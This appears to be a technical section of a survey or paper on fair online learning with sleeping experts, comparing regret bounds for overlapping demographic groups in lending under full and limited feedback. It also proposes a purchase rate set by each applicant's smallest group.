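Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018), in *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*, had earlier proved a slightly looser two-sided bound for multiplicative weights, L ≥ (1 − 4η)L*. They used it instead to study whether a learner that combines rules treats two disjoint groups equally when each available rule has the same error rate in both.

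One common learner may not, as an example with two rules and 10,000 people shows. The sequence has four phases of 2,500, and in each phase one rule is always right and the other always wrong:

| Phase | Group that applies | Rule that is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First group | Rule 1 |
| 2 | Second group | Rule 2 |
| 3 | First group | Rule 2 |
| 4 | Second group | Rule 1 |

Both rules err on half of each group. A single copy of multiplicative weights shifts most of its weight to rule 1 in the first phase and still follows that rule for most of the second. After two phases the rules have made equally many mistakes, and the pattern repeats with rule 2. With the usual learning rate, the learner errs on about 3 per cent of the first group and 97 per cent of the second. Its overall regret is still zero, because it makes 5,000 mistakes in total, the same number as each rule.

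With a separate copy of the learner for each group, both error rates are close to 50 per cent. Each copy matches the best rule for its group, and every rule has the same error rate in both groups. Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues also show that the error rates can become unequal if the copies do better than every fixed rule. An algorithm that tracks changes in the best rule over time may err on half of one group and almost nobody in the other. In their construction, the adversary makes whichever rule the learner favours wrong for the first group. For the second group, one rule is right throughout an initial stretch and the other is right from then on. The stretches are sized so that each rule makes as many mistakes on one group as on the other, but the tracking algorithm avoids nearly all mistakes on the second group by switching rules once.

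The argument for incentive compatibility also fails for such algorithms, because its last step assumes that a learner with a shorter list cannot do much better than the best rule left on it. AdaNormalHedge did so in the lending example when rule F was hidden, doing 0.20 per person better than the only rule that young applicants had revealed.

A fixed learning rate is inconvenient because the best rate depends on the size of the intersection. *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning* (Guzmán, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2021) shows that Hedge still does not beat the best rule by much when its rate falls as people arrive. With full feedback, its regret on m people with N rules then lies between −½√(m ln N) and √(m ln N). A group can therefore gain at most 1.5√(m ln N) from an intersection by hiding rules. For two rules, this is about 4 mistakes per hundred people in an intersection of 1,000 and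 0.4 per hundred in one of 100,000.

Some low-regret algorithms have no such lower limit. Guzmán and colleagues also analyse a popular method that saves computation by replacing each loss function with a straight-line approximation. They use it to forecast a sequence whose first half is all zeros and whose second half is all ones. The best constant forecast is one half, and the method's total loss is lower than that forecast's by an amount proportional to the length of the sequence. A lender that replaced multiplicative weights with another low-regret algorithm would have to check that the new algorithm also had the two-sided property.

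### The search for an efficient method

Blum and Lykouris leave open whether a method can be incentive compatible without its computation growing exponentially with the number of groups. The question still appears to be open.

Later research under the same name concerns a different kind of manipulation. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) studies forecasters who may misreport their beliefs to gain influence over the learner's predictions. Its algorithms keep regret low and make honesty the best strategy for forecasters who consider only the current round. For forecasters who plan ahead, it identifies an incentive-compatible algorithm whose regret diminished in experiments. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) analyzes that case theoretically, and its proof assumes independent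 beliefs.

Honest forecasts would not prevent the manipulation in the lending example. Rules E, F and G all give their true advice, and the young applicants' organization gains by leaving one of them out. The organization also cares about young people's losses, not how often the lender follows its rules.

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) describes a closer approach. Outsiders examine an existing model and submit a group together with a rule that does better on it. The organizer tests each submission on held-out data and, if the improvement is real, adds the rule to the model for members of that group. If a later addition harms a group whose submission the organizer has already accepted, the updated model can revert to an earlier version for that group, so its error never rises by much. Nobody has to list the groups in advance, and the number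 of possible intersections does not matter.

Even with this protection, an organization can hurt its own group by revealing a rule. Suppose the lender starts with rule E for all young applicants. If their organization submits rule F for all of them, their average loss falls from 0.30 to 0.15. The rural organization can then no longer improve the decisions on young rural applicants with rule G, so the average stays at 0.15. If the young applicants' organization withholds rule F, the lender accepts rule G for rural applicants and the young applicants' average loss falls to 0.10. The order of submissions therefore creates the same incentive to withhold rules as AdaNormalHedge does.

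However, the organization has a better option than hiding rule F. It can submit F for all young applicants and then submit rule E for the young urban ones alone, which lowers the average to 0.075. The framework allows this because participants can name any subgroup. This approach reaches the same result as separate learners without creating one for every intersection, but somebody has to notice that this intersection needs its own rule.

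The guarantees of Globus-Harris and colleagues apply to one fixed population for which the organizer already has representative data with known outcomes. An adversary who changes the applicants over time would invalidate the tests. A lender with one-sided feedback sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts, so it lacks representative data and cannot check a rule that would have accepted applicants it refused.

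## One exploration schedule for everyone, and phases that adapt to groups

Blum and Lykouris's other two methods for limited feedback run a single sleeping-experts algorithm for all applicants, as in the full-feedback case. A copy of a rule made for young applicants then learns from every young applicant whose outcome the lender buys for that group, whatever other groups the applicant belongs to, and the bounds no longer grow exponentially with the number of groups. The lender chooses which outcomes to buy using a fixed schedule that ignores groups in the first method and a separate schedule for each group in the second.

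### The fixed schedule

The first method works as follows:

1. The lender divides the T applicants, in order of arrival, into T^(2/3) phases of T^(1/3) people.
2. In each phase, it picks one applicant at random and buys that person's outcome. For everyone else, it draws a rule from those awake and follows it.
3. At the end of the phase, AdaNormalHedge updates the counters of the sleeping experts that were awake for the chosen applicant.

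A million applicants make 10,000 phases of 100 people.

The regret bound for a group g takes four steps. As before, constants are left out.

The first step averages over the random choice. For each member of g, take the learner's expected loss minus the loss of g's best rule, and for everyone else take zero. As in the single-group version, the chosen applicant stands in for the whole phase, so the phase's total is T^(1/3) times the expected value for that applicant. Adding up the phases gives

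Reg(g) = T^(1/3) · E[regret on the members of g whose outcomes the lender bought].

The second step applies the sleeping-experts guarantee to those members. If there are M_g of them, the regret on them is at most √(M_g log N), so

Reg(g) ≤ T^(1/3) · E[√(M_g log N)].

The third step replaces M_g by its expected value. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, so the replacement can only raise the bound. The lender chooses each member with probability T^(−1/3), so the expected value of M_g is T_g · T^(−1/3).

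The fourth step substitutes this value for M_g and moves the leading factor T^(1/3) inside the square root, where it becomes T^(2/3):

Reg(g) ≤ √(T^(1/3) · T_g · log N).

Taking the horizon back out of the root leaves a factor of T^(1/6) in front of √(T_g log N).

The lender also pays for the outcomes it buys from members of g, about T_g · T^(−1/3) of them. Since T is at least T_g, this is never more than T^(1/6) · √T_g, so it does not change the order of the bound. Blum and Lykouris state the result as O(T^(1/6) · T_g^(1/2) · √(log N)). (The restatement in their appendix has the exponent −1/2 on T_g, which is a misprint.)

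The averaging step assumes that the adversary's choice of applicants in a phase does not depend on when the lender makes its purchase. Suppose instead that in every phase, 60 per cent of applicants up to and including the purchase repay, and everyone after it defaults. The lender only buys outcomes from the first part, so it learns to grant everyone. The purchase falls halfway through the phase on average, so granting everyone errs on about 70 per cent of applicants and refusing everyone on about 30 per cent. The lender can prevent this by buying each applicant's outcome independently with probability T^(−1/3). The adversary then has to fix each outcome before it knows whether the lender will buy it, and the bound keeps the same order.

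### How many outcomes each group gets

The fixed schedule gives every applicant the same chance of being chosen, 1 per cent when T is a million, so it yields very few outcomes from small groups. The table compares the number of outcomes the lender collects from each group with T_g^(2/3), the number it would collect by running the same method on that group alone. The last column gives the regret bound, ignoring constants and logarithms.

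| Group size T_g | Outcomes bought | T_g^(2/3) | Excess mistakes allowed per hundred members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 5,000 | 6,300 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 464 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 22 | 100 |

The largest group gets nearly as many outcomes as it would on its own, but the group of 10,000 gets less than a quarter of the number it would get on its own. For the group of 100, the lender buys one outcome on average. If the group's members all arrive in different phases, there is a 37 per cent chance that the lender buys none and so has no evidence about which of the group's rules is best.

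The bound gives no guarantee for a group of T^(1/3) people or fewer, because T^(1/6) · √T_g is then at least T_g, so the bound holds even if the algorithm makes a mistake on every member. With the logarithm included, the threshold is T^(1/3) · ln N, or about 460 people for a million applicants and 100 sleeping experts.

A group's bound also gets worse when more people from outside the group apply. If the group stays at 10,000 people while the total grows from a million to a billion, the phases grow from 100 people to 1,000. The lender then observes ten outcomes from the group instead of 100, and the bound rises from 1,000 excess mistakes to about 3,160. If the group keeps a constant share of applicants, T_g grows in step with T and the bound is of order T_g^(2/3). This is the best possible rate in pay-for-feedback, but not in apple tasting, where Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues obtain √T for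 a single group. Blum and Lykouris therefore consider the method suitable when every group is well represented.

Shorter phases would help small groups and hurt large ones. With phases of b people, the lender buys T_g/b outcomes from group g, and the regret from limited information is about √(b · T_g). These two amounts are equal when b is T_g^(1/3), which is 10 for a group of 1,000 and 100 for the whole population of a million. If the lender cuts the phases from 100 people to 10, the sum of the two for the group of 1,000 falls from about 330 to 200. But the lender then buys 100,000 outcomes overall instead of 10,000, and most of the extra purchases come from people outside the group.

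### An efficient version for large families of rules

The fixed schedule works with any full-feedback algorithm whose regret on each group is of order √T_g, because the argument above requires only that property. Acharya and colleagues therefore combine it with their two-layer method, in which each group has its own learner and AdaNormalHedge chooses among the learners. They add the loss for observing an outcome to the loss from the decision, whereas Blum and Lykouris count only the loss for observing it. This adds at most one to the total loss per observed outcome and does not change the order of the bound.

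Their result covers families of rules with a small separator set. A separator set is a set of application forms such that any two rules disagree on at least one of them. Suppose the form has 20 yes-or-no questions, and each rule grants a loan if the applicant answers "yes" to every question in some chosen subset. There are 2^20 such rules, or about a million, but 20 forms are enough to separate them. Each form answers "no" to a different question and "yes" to the rest, and a rule rejects it exactly when the rule's subset includes the question answered "no".

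If the separator set has s forms, the regret of group g is of order

T^(1/6) · √T_g · (√(s^(3/2) · log |F_g|) + √(log k)).

The lender no longer has to store a weight for every rule and needs only an optimizer that finds the rule with the lowest loss on past applicants, but the bound is larger. With ten groups and the million rules above, the factor in brackets is about 37, whereas √(ln N) for the full list of sleeping experts is about 4. Among a million applicants, and still ignoring constants, the efficient version's bound guarantees something only for groups of more than about 135,000 people, compared with about 1,600 for the full list.

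### Phases that end when a group reaches its limit

Blum and Lykouris's second method gives each group its own purchases at a rate that depends on its size. The lender needs to know, or estimate by repeated doubling, the size of every group, whereas the fixed schedule requires only T. Each phase proceeds as follows:

1. The lender sets a counter to zero for each group. For each group g, it also draws a random position between 1 and T_g^(1/4).
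2. Each applicant raises the counter of every group to which they belong. When g's counter reaches its random position, the lender buys that applicant's outcome and records the losses of the rules in F_g.
3. The phase ends as soon as some group's counter reaches its limit, T_g^(1/4). If another group's random position has not yet come up, the lender records a loss of zero for all of that group's rules.
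4. The lender passes the recorded losses to the sleeping-experts algorithm, which updates its weights.

The paper gives the range of the random position as 1 to T_g, which cannot be what Blum and Lykouris intended. Each member would then have only a 1/T_g chance of being at the chosen position, so the lender would expect to buy about one outcome per group over the whole sequence, even for a group of a million. Their proof uses a chance of T_g^(−1/4) per member, which requires the range 1 to T_g^(1/4).

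With that range, the lender expects to buy T_g^(3/4) outcomes for each group. For a group of 100, this is about 32, compared with one under the fixed schedule. For a group of 10,000 it is 1,000 instead of 100, and for 500,000 it is about 18,800 instead of 5,000. The expected number is above T_g^(2/3) for all three groups and doesn't depend on the horizon.

When the learner obtains an observation for one group, it updates only that group's rules, even if the applicant belongs to several groups. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), by contrast, the learner observes users comparing alternatives and uses each comparison to update the scores of every group that contains the user.

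### Where the exponent 3/4 comes from

Blum and Lykouris bound the regret from limited information much as they do for the fixed schedule. A phase contains at most T_g^(1/4) members of g. If it contains fewer, they add imaginary members, on whom every rule has zero loss, to reach that number. The regret in a phase is then T_g^(1/4) times the expected regret at g's random position.

At most T_g phases contain a member of g, so the sleeping-experts guarantee limits the regret on the recorded losses to √(T_g log N). Multiplying this by the factor of T_g^(1/4) for each phase brings the regret from limited information to at most T_g^(3/4) · √(log N).

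Blum and Lykouris allow for as many as T_g phases because other groups can end a phase early. If each phase contained the full number of members, T_g^(3/4) phases would be enough. Suppose the lender lists only two groups, everyone and a minority of 10,000, and the minority arrives evenly mixed among a million applicants. The limit for everyone is about 32, so a phase usually ends before it contains one member of the minority. The 10,000 members are spread over about 8,600 phases.

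The count of T_g phases also explains the limit of T_g^(1/4). With a limit of T_g^c, the same calculation gives T_g^(c+1/2) for limited information and T_g^(1−c) for purchases. The two exponents are equal when c is 1/4, where both are 3/4.

Members of g also bear the cost of purchases that the lender makes for other groups. Blum and Lykouris consider two cases for another group h:

- If h is no larger than g, the lender buys about T_h^(3/4) outcomes for h in total, which is at most T_g^(3/4).
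- If h is larger, it may contain all of g. The lender chooses each member of g on behalf of h with probability T_h^(−1/4), so it buys at most T_g · T_h^(−1/4) of their outcomes for h, which is again at most T_g^(3/4).

Each of the k groups adds at most T_g^(3/4), and the full bound is O(k · T_g^(3/4) · √(log N)). The number of groups affects only the purchases, so the calculation gives a factor of k + √(log N), and the product in the theorem is larger than necessary. Even with the sum, the purchases alone could cover every member of g if k is at least T_g^(1/4), so with 20 groups the bound is useless for any group of up to 160,000 people.

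This worst case assumes that every group overlaps heavily with g. Suppose 20,000 applicants divide evenly into two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands. With these 11 groups, the theorem allows for up to 11,000 purchases among the 10,000 women. But each woman belongs to only three groups, and her chance of being chosen is 10 per cent as a woman, 12.6 per cent as a member of her ethnic group and 11.9 per cent as a member of her age band. The lender therefore buys the outcomes of about 3,070 women, or 31 per cent. In this example, the number of purchases depends more on how many groups each person belongs to than on the total number of groups.

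### A gap in the proof

The proof for the adaptive phases has a gap, because the losses for each group's rules come from a different person and the proof does not justify combining them. The proof for the fixed schedule does not have this gap, since all the losses that AdaNormalHedge receives at the end of a phase come from the same person.

Luo and Schapire (2015), in *Achieving All with No Parameters*, compare each rule's loss with the learner's loss in the same round, which is the weighted average of the losses of all the rules awake in that round. When those losses come from different people, the average is not the learner's loss on any one person, and it need not match the learner's average loss on any group. Blum and Lykouris miss this in their proof because they write the learner's loss on members of g as a sum over the rules in F_g alone, although the learner may follow another group's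 rule for a person who also belongs to that group.

The gap matters, as an example with 160,000 young and 160,000 rural applicants shows. The two groups share 40,000 people, and each has one rule:

| Loss per person | Young, urban (120,000) | Young, rural (40,000) | Older, rural (120,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule H, for young applicants | 0.5 | 0.5 | asleep |
| Rule J, for rural applicants | asleep | 1 | 0 |

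The limit for each group is 20. Suppose that every phase contains 20 young and 20 rural applicants, including five who are both, and that the last to arrive is one of those five. Both groups then reach their limits together, and the lender obtains an outcome for each group in every phase. The recorded loss of rule H is always 0.5. The recorded loss of rule J is 1 if the chosen rural applicant is young and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25. Because rule J has the lower average recorded loss, AdaNormalHedge soon follows it for nearly all the young rural applicants, even though rule J is always wrong on them.

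The average loss of young applicants is then 0.625, whereas rule H alone would give 0.5. Their regret is about 20,000, or 12.5 per hundred members, before counting any purchases. This rate stays the same if both groups grow in the same proportions, so the regret is linear in T_g and the theorem fails for the algorithm as described. Rural applicants are also worse off. Their average loss is 0.25, and following rule H for the shared members would have halved it to 0.125.

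AdaNormalHedge avoids this mistake with full feedback or the fixed schedule. When an older rural applicant arrives, rule J is the only rule awake, so the learner's loss equals rule J's loss and J gains no credit. The algorithm compares J with rule H only on young rural applicants, where J does worse.

Ling and Ziani describe a similar failure in methods that recommend items to users in overlapping groups. In their example, 80 per cent of users belong only to group A and value only item x. The other 20 per cent value only item y, and half of them belong only to group B and half to both groups. Item x does so well with the users who belong only to A that the methods eventually recommend it to users in both groups as well. Always recommending y would give members of B an average value of 0.55, but the methods give them at most 0.30 in the long run.

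Two changes to Blum and Lykouris's algorithm close the gap. The first is to compare each rule with the learner's own loss on the same person. When the lender obtains an outcome for group g, it can calculate the loss of every rule awake for that applicant, including other groups' rules, and therefore the learner's expected loss. It then adds the learner's loss minus the rule's loss to the regret counter of each of g's rules. In the example, rule J's counter would not rise on older rural applicants and would fall on young ones.

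The lender needs the second change when groups differ in size. With separate purchases, a small group's rules are updated more often than a large group's. The proof of AdaNormalHedge requires the weighted changes in the regret counters to cancel on average, and they no longer do. Luo and Schapire give a version of the algorithm for experts that each have a confidence between 0 and 1, by which the learner multiplies the expert's weight. The lender can set the confidence of each rule to its group's purchase rate, T_g^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for a group of 10,000 and 0.033 for a group of 810,000. A rule from the smaller group then receives three times as many updates per member and has three times the confidence, and the expected changes for each applicant again sum to zero.

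The proof of AdaNormalHedge then carries over in expectation, provided that the order of applicants does not depend on the lender's random draws. A rule's scale counter rises only when the lender buys an outcome for its group, so its expected value is at most T_g^(3/4). Each member has a chance of T_g^(−1/4) of being chosen, so the regret from limited information is at most

T_g^(1/4) · √(3 · T_g^(3/4) · (ln N + ln B)),

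where B is the same slowly growing term as under full feedback. This is of order T_g^(5/8), which is smaller than the T_g^(3/4) in the original proof. The purchases still cost up to k · T_g^(3/4), so the bound that Blum and Lykouris state does hold for the corrected algorithm. For a group of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret from limited information is about 316, while the lender buys 1,000 outcomes for that group alone. With the correction in place, the lender is buying more outcomes than it needs.

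## Setting the exploration rate by a person's smallest group

The corrected adaptive phases still waste purchases, because an outcome bought for one group updates only that group's rules. The lender could buy fewer outcomes if each one updated the rules of every group the applicant belongs to. This bears on whether a learner can guarantee every group regret of order T_g^(2/3), the best possible rate in pay-for-feedback, without running a separate learner for every intersection, which Blum and Lykouris left open.

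Later papers study closely related problems but do not answer the question. Acharya and colleagues made the fixed schedule efficient for large families of rules, but their bound still contains the factor T^(1/6). Ling and Ziani study a platform that receives users' ratings only for the items it recommends. Their only regret bound for overlapping groups comes from using a learner for each intersection, and it grows with the square root of the number of intersections inside the group. They also prove that no policy can have regret below the order of the square root of the group's expected size. This lower bound does not depend on the number of intersections, and they leave the gap between the two bounds to future work.

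We found no published answer, but existing tools are enough to construct one. Because the argument is new, we give it step by step.

### One purchase for all of an applicant's groups

Suppose that the lender knows the size of every group, that one group contains everyone, and that nothing the lender does affects who applies or who would repay. Each round has four steps:

1. The lender finds the smallest group to which the applicant belongs. If that group has S members, the lender buys the outcome with probability q = S^(−1/3).
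2. If it does not buy the outcome, it draws one of the awake sleeping experts and follows it. No weights change.
3. If it buys the outcome, it calculates the loss ℓ of every awake expert on this applicant, and the expected loss L of drawing one of them. For each awake expert it records r = (L − ℓ)/q.
4. It multiplies the weight of each awake expert by 1 + ηr, where the learning rate η depends on the size of that expert's group.

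Among a million applicants, someone who belongs only to the group of everyone has a 1 per cent chance of being chosen. A member of a group of 8,000 has a 5 per cent chance, and a member of a group of 1,000 has a 10 per cent chance. Dividing each outcome by q, the person's chance of being chosen, corrects for these differences. An outcome from someone with a 5 per cent chance counts for 20 people, and one from someone with a 1 per cent chance counts for 100, so the data used for the rules for everyone still give an unbiased picture of the whole population.

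The algorithm updates all awake experts on the same applicant, comparing each expert's loss with the lender's expected loss on that applicant. It therefore avoids the error in the adaptive phases, which came from combining losses from different people.

The recorded differences can be as large as 20 or 100. *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits* (Nguyen and Mehta, 2024) notes that the analysis of AdaNormalHedge relies on losses between 0 and 1, so it does not apply directly to such estimates. The update in step 4 comes instead from *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* (Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven, 2014), which gives each expert its own learning rate.

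Suppose rules C and D each have one copy for everyone, one for young applicants and one for rural applicants. Of a million applicants, 8,000 are rural and more than 8,000 are young. The first applicant is older and rural, and the lender happens to buy the outcome, which shows that rule D is right. The lender's expected loss is 1/2, so r is 10 for both awake copies of rule D and −10 for both awake copies of rule C. With the learning rates derived below, the weights of the rural copies change by 3.3 per cent and those of the global copies by 0.13 per cent. The rural weights change more because a smaller group will have fewer observations, so each one matters more.

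### How the horizon drops out of the bound

All N sleeping experts start with a weight of 1/N, so the total is 1. In each round the lender follows awake expert i with probability proportional to η_i·w_i, the expert's learning rate times its weight. The differences between the lender's expected loss and each awake expert's loss therefore sum to zero when weighted by η_i·w_i. Each weight changes by its weighted difference divided by q, so the changes also sum to zero. The total weight stays at exactly 1, which means no single weight can exceed 1.

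The other half of the argument bounds the weight of expert i from below. For any x of at least −1/2, ln(1 + x) ≥ x − x². If every η_i·r_t(i) is at least −1/2, it follows that

0 ≥ ln(final weight of i) ≥ −ln N + η_i Σ_t r_t(i) − η_i² Σ_t r_t(i)².

Rearranging gives

Σ_t r_t(i) ≤ (ln N)/η_i + η_i Σ_t r_t(i)².

Both sums cover only the rounds in which expert i is awake and the lender buys the outcome. In all other rounds r_t(i) is zero.

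Suppose that expert i is a copy made for group g. It is awake only for members of g, whose smallest group has at most T_g members, so q is never below T_g^(−1/3). The lender records (L − ℓ)/q with probability q, so r equals L − ℓ on average. Its square averages (L − ℓ)²/q, which is at most T_g^(1/3). Over T_g rounds the squares therefore add up to at most T_g^(4/3) in expectation, and

expected regret from limited information ≤ (ln N)/η_i + η_i · T_g^(4/3).

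The best learning rate is η_i = √(ln N)/T_g^(2/3), which gives a bound of 2·T_g^(2/3)·√(ln N). Since r can be as low as −T_g^(1/3), this rate satisfies the condition on η_i·r_t(i) if T_g is at least 8(ln N)^(3/2), or about 79 people for 100 sleeping experts. For smaller groups, the lender caps the rate at T_g^(−1/3)/2 so that no weight becomes negative.

The horizon does not appear in the bound because the squared terms come only from expert i. Gaillard and colleagues contrast this with older bounds that are the same for every expert. When some experts sleep, those bounds also depend on rounds in which the expert in question is asleep and others are awake. The bound for a rural rule would then grow with noise in the estimates for urban applicants. Sun and colleagues say that the 2014 paper stated its bound for sleeping experts without an application, and that their own work on fast rates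 under full feedback is perhaps the first. Pay-for-feedback instead uses the bound to confine the noise caused by rare purchases to the group it affects.

### The price of many groups

The lender also pays for the outcomes. Adding up the purchases that each group would require by itself gives one bound on the purchases from members of g. A group h no larger than g needs at most T_h^(2/3), which is no more than T_g^(2/3), and a larger group chooses members of g at a lower rate than g does. Each of the k groups therefore adds at most T_g^(2/3), for a total of at most k·T_g^(2/3).

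That count is too high, because only the smallest group of each person determines the rate. Let n_h be the number of members of g whose smallest group is h, with ties broken in a fixed order. Since n_h is at most T_h,

expected purchases in g = Σ_h n_h · T_h^(−1/3) ≤ Σ_h n_h^(2/3) ≤ k^(1/3) · T_g^(2/3).

The last step applies Hölder's inequality, as in the bound for separate learners, but here the sum is over k groups instead of up to 2^k intersections.

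In the earlier example of 20,000 applicants divided evenly into two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands, each applicant's smallest group is their ethnic group, which has 4,000 members. The lender buys each outcome with a probability of 6.3 per cent, so it buys about 630 outcomes from the 10,000 women. With the adaptive phases, it would buy about 3,070.

Adding the two costs gives a regret of at most (2√(ln N) + k^(1/3))·T_g^(2/3). With many groups the purchases dominate, so the lender should buy less often. If it multiplies every purchase probability by a constant c, the purchases change by a factor of c and the regret from limited information by a factor of 1/√c, once the learning rates are adjusted. The best choice is c = (ln N)^(1/3)/k^(2/9), with probabilities capped at 1, and the result is

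subgroup regret of g ≤ 3 · k^(1/9) · (ln N)^(1/3) · T_g^(2/3)

for every group with at least 8·k^(1/3)·ln N members.

For a single group, this bound is the same as the one for the best purchase schedule without overlap. Apart from the larger N, overlap multiplies the bound by only k^(1/9), which is 1.3 for ten groups and 2.2 for a thousand. The lender stores one weight per sleeping expert, as it does under full feedback, and doesn't need to list the intersections.

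The bound is still large for small groups. With ten groups and 100 sleeping experts, it allows about 6 excess mistakes per hundred members in a group of a million, 30 in a group of 10,000, and 64 in a group of 1,000. It gives no guarantee for groups smaller than about 270 people.

### Why the number of groups still matters

A result by Nguyen and Mehta seems at first to rule out any such guarantee. They study sleeping bandits, where each action is available only in some rounds and the learner sees only the loss of the action it takes. They prove that if an algorithm has the best possible regret in terms of the horizon, then on some sequence its regret against one action is proportional to the number of rounds in which that action is available.

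In their construction, one action is always available and has small losses. The others become available one at a time, in separate stretches, and have large losses. To keep its regret against the first action low, the learner must try the others only rarely, so in at least one stretch it almost certainly never tries the newly available action. If that action had been better, the learner would not have detected this.

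The construction needs a number of actions that grows with the horizon, and Nguyen and Mehta note that the construction does not cover algorithms whose regret bounds grow strongly with the number of actions. Pay-for-feedback also differs because a purchase reveals the losses of all awake rules at a known price. But the same conflict between large and small groups remains, and it shows that the factor k^(1/9) is necessary.

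Suppose that a large group consists of k separate smaller groups of m people each, so that T_g = km. The rules are "grant everyone" and "refuse everyone", and granting is slightly better throughout. Suppose also that a learner guarantees every group, large or small, a regret of at most C times its size to the power 2/3. The two guarantees pull in opposite directions:

- Every purchase costs the large group at least half a mistake compared with granting. The lender can therefore buy at most 2C·(km)^(2/3) outcomes, which is 2C·m^(2/3)/k^(1/3) per small group on average.
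- In any one small group, refusing might be slightly better instead. To keep its regret there below C·m^(2/3), the lender has to detect a difference of order C/m^(1/3) per person. This takes about m^(2/3)/C² outcomes from that group, and outcomes from the other groups do not help.

Both conditions can hold only if C³ is at least of order k^(1/3), so C must be at least of order k^(1/9). This assumes the small groups are large enough for the difference to be possible. The upper bound therefore has the right dependence on the number of groups, except for the logarithmic factor.

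In pay-for-feedback, a learner can therefore avoid both the exponential factor of separate learners and the horizon term of the fixed schedule. A lender could favour small groups by buying more outcomes, or large groups by buying fewer, but it cannot improve the remaining factor for all groups at once.

### Unknown sizes, hidden rules and free information

A lender rarely knows in advance how many members of each group will apply. It can start with a guess of one for every group and double a group's guess whenever the group outgrows it. With each doubling, it permanently deactivates the group's current sleeping experts and activates a new set with a learning rate suited to the new guess. When the n-th member of a group arrives, the guess is at least n, so the group's purchase rate is at most n^(−1/3). Summing these rates gives a bound on purchases at most 50% higher than if the group sizes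 were known. For large groups, the regret from limited information roughly triples. The doubling also multiplies the number of sleeping experts by about log T, which adds a term of order log log T to ln N.

The assumption that applicants do not react to the lender's purchases is harder to remove. If they do react, each estimate is still correct on average, because the lender decides at random whether to buy. The bound therefore still holds against any one rule chosen in advance, but it may not hold against the rule that turns out best, because which rule is best may depend on which outcomes the lender bought.

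The algorithm is not incentive compatible, because it keeps a single weight for each sleeping expert, as AdaNormalHedge does. In the lending example with rules E, F and G, the young applicants' organization still gains by hiding rule F.

Under one-sided feedback the lender can do at least as well as in pay-for-feedback, so the bound of order T_g^(2/3) carries over. It may not be the best possible there, since Raman and colleagues achieve √T for a single group. Their method keeps the noise small by taking a weighted average of the squared estimates over all rules, but the usual analysis then requires one learning rate for all experts. With a separate rate for each expert, the bound instead contains that expert's own squared estimates, which can be large. If the lender grants loans with a small probability p, the squared estimate for a rule that advises granting averages about 1/p whenever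 the applicant would repay. Reaching √T_g for all overlapping groups would require an algorithm that combines separate learning rates with the weighted average.

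## Which guarantee is strongest for which group

Blum and Lykouris remark that none of their three guarantees for limited feedback dominates the others. Setting each person's exploration rate by the smallest group they belong to gives a fourth bound. Which of the four is lowest for a given group depends on the group's size, its share of all applicants, and the number of other groups on the list.

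### The penalty factor

The best possible order of regret in pay-for-feedback is T_g^(2/3) for a group of T_g members. Dividing a bound by this amount gives its penalty factor, which measures how far the bound is from the best possible one. For the fixed schedule,

T^(1/6) · T_g^(1/2) = T_g^(2/3) · (T/T_g)^(1/6),

so the penalty factor is (T/T_g)^(1/6). The same division gives the other factors:

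| Method | Penalty factor | Informative for groups larger than |
|---|---|---|
| Separate learners | 2^(k/3) | 2^k |
| Fixed schedule | (T/T_g)^(1/6) | T^(1/3) |
| Adaptive phases (corrected) | k · T_g^(1/12) | k^4 |
| Smallest-group rate | k^(1/9) | k^(1/3) |

A bound is informative only if it is below T_g, so the penalty factor must be smaller than T_g^(1/3). The last column follows from this condition. For the smallest-group rate, the factor is k^(1/3) with the basic purchase probabilities and k^(1/9) when the lender lowers those probabilities to suit the number of groups.

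These factors leave out constants and logarithms, and they compare upper bounds on regret, not the regret a lender would see. For example, Ling and Ziani write that their bound for separate learners, which grows with the number of intersections, does not show that the method is slow in every environment without a matching lower bound.

All four bounds also hold under one-sided feedback, but in that setting the factor can fall below 1. For an isolated group, EXP4.AT has regret of order √T_g, which corresponds to a factor of T_g^(−1/6), or about 0.2 for a group of 10,000 members.

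### Where the bounds cross

Separate learners have a lower factor than the fixed schedule when 2^(k/3) < (T/T_g)^(1/6), or equivalently 4^k < T/T_g. The group must therefore make up less than 4^(−k) of all applicants, which is 1/64 for three groups, 1/1,024 for five, and about one in a million for ten.

A group with such a small share may have too few members for the bound to be informative. It needs more than 2^k members, so the horizon has to exceed 8^k. That is 512 people for three groups but about 1.07 billion for ten. Among a million applicants, separate learners give the best informative bound of the original three for the following group sizes:

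- With three groups, between 8 and 15,625 members.
- With six groups, between 64 and 244 members.
- With seven or more groups, no size at all.

This calculation assumes that every combination of memberships occurs. If only I_g intersections occur inside the group, the condition becomes T_g/T < 1/I_g². A group with 20 intersections, like the women in the earlier example with 11 groups, would do better with separate learners if it made up less than 1/400 of applicants, or fewer than 2,500 in a million, however many groups are on the list.

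Adaptive phases have a lower factor than the fixed schedule for groups with fewer than T^(2/3)/k^4 members, and a lower factor than separate learners for groups with fewer than 16^k/k^12 members. Their bound is informative only for groups with more than k^4 members. With two or more groups, a group can meet all three conditions only if k^16 < 16^k, which requires at least 17 groups, and T > k^12. For 17 groups, k^12 is about 583 trillion, roughly 70,000 times the world's population. So for any realistic number of people, one of the other two original methods has a better bound wherever the bound for adaptive phases is informative.

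The factor k in that bound is a worst case. If the groups overlapped so little that this factor disappeared, adaptive phases would beat the fixed schedule for any group with fewer than T^(2/3) members, which is 10,000 when there are a million applicants. But separate learners also do well when there is little overlap, because each group then contains few intersections.

The smallest-group rate has a lower factor than the fixed schedule for any group whose share of applicants is below k^(−2/3). That threshold is 48 per cent for three groups, 22 per cent for ten and 4.6 per cent for a hundred. Above it the fixed schedule is better, but its factor is never below 1, so its advantage is at most 13 per cent with three groups and 29 per cent with ten.

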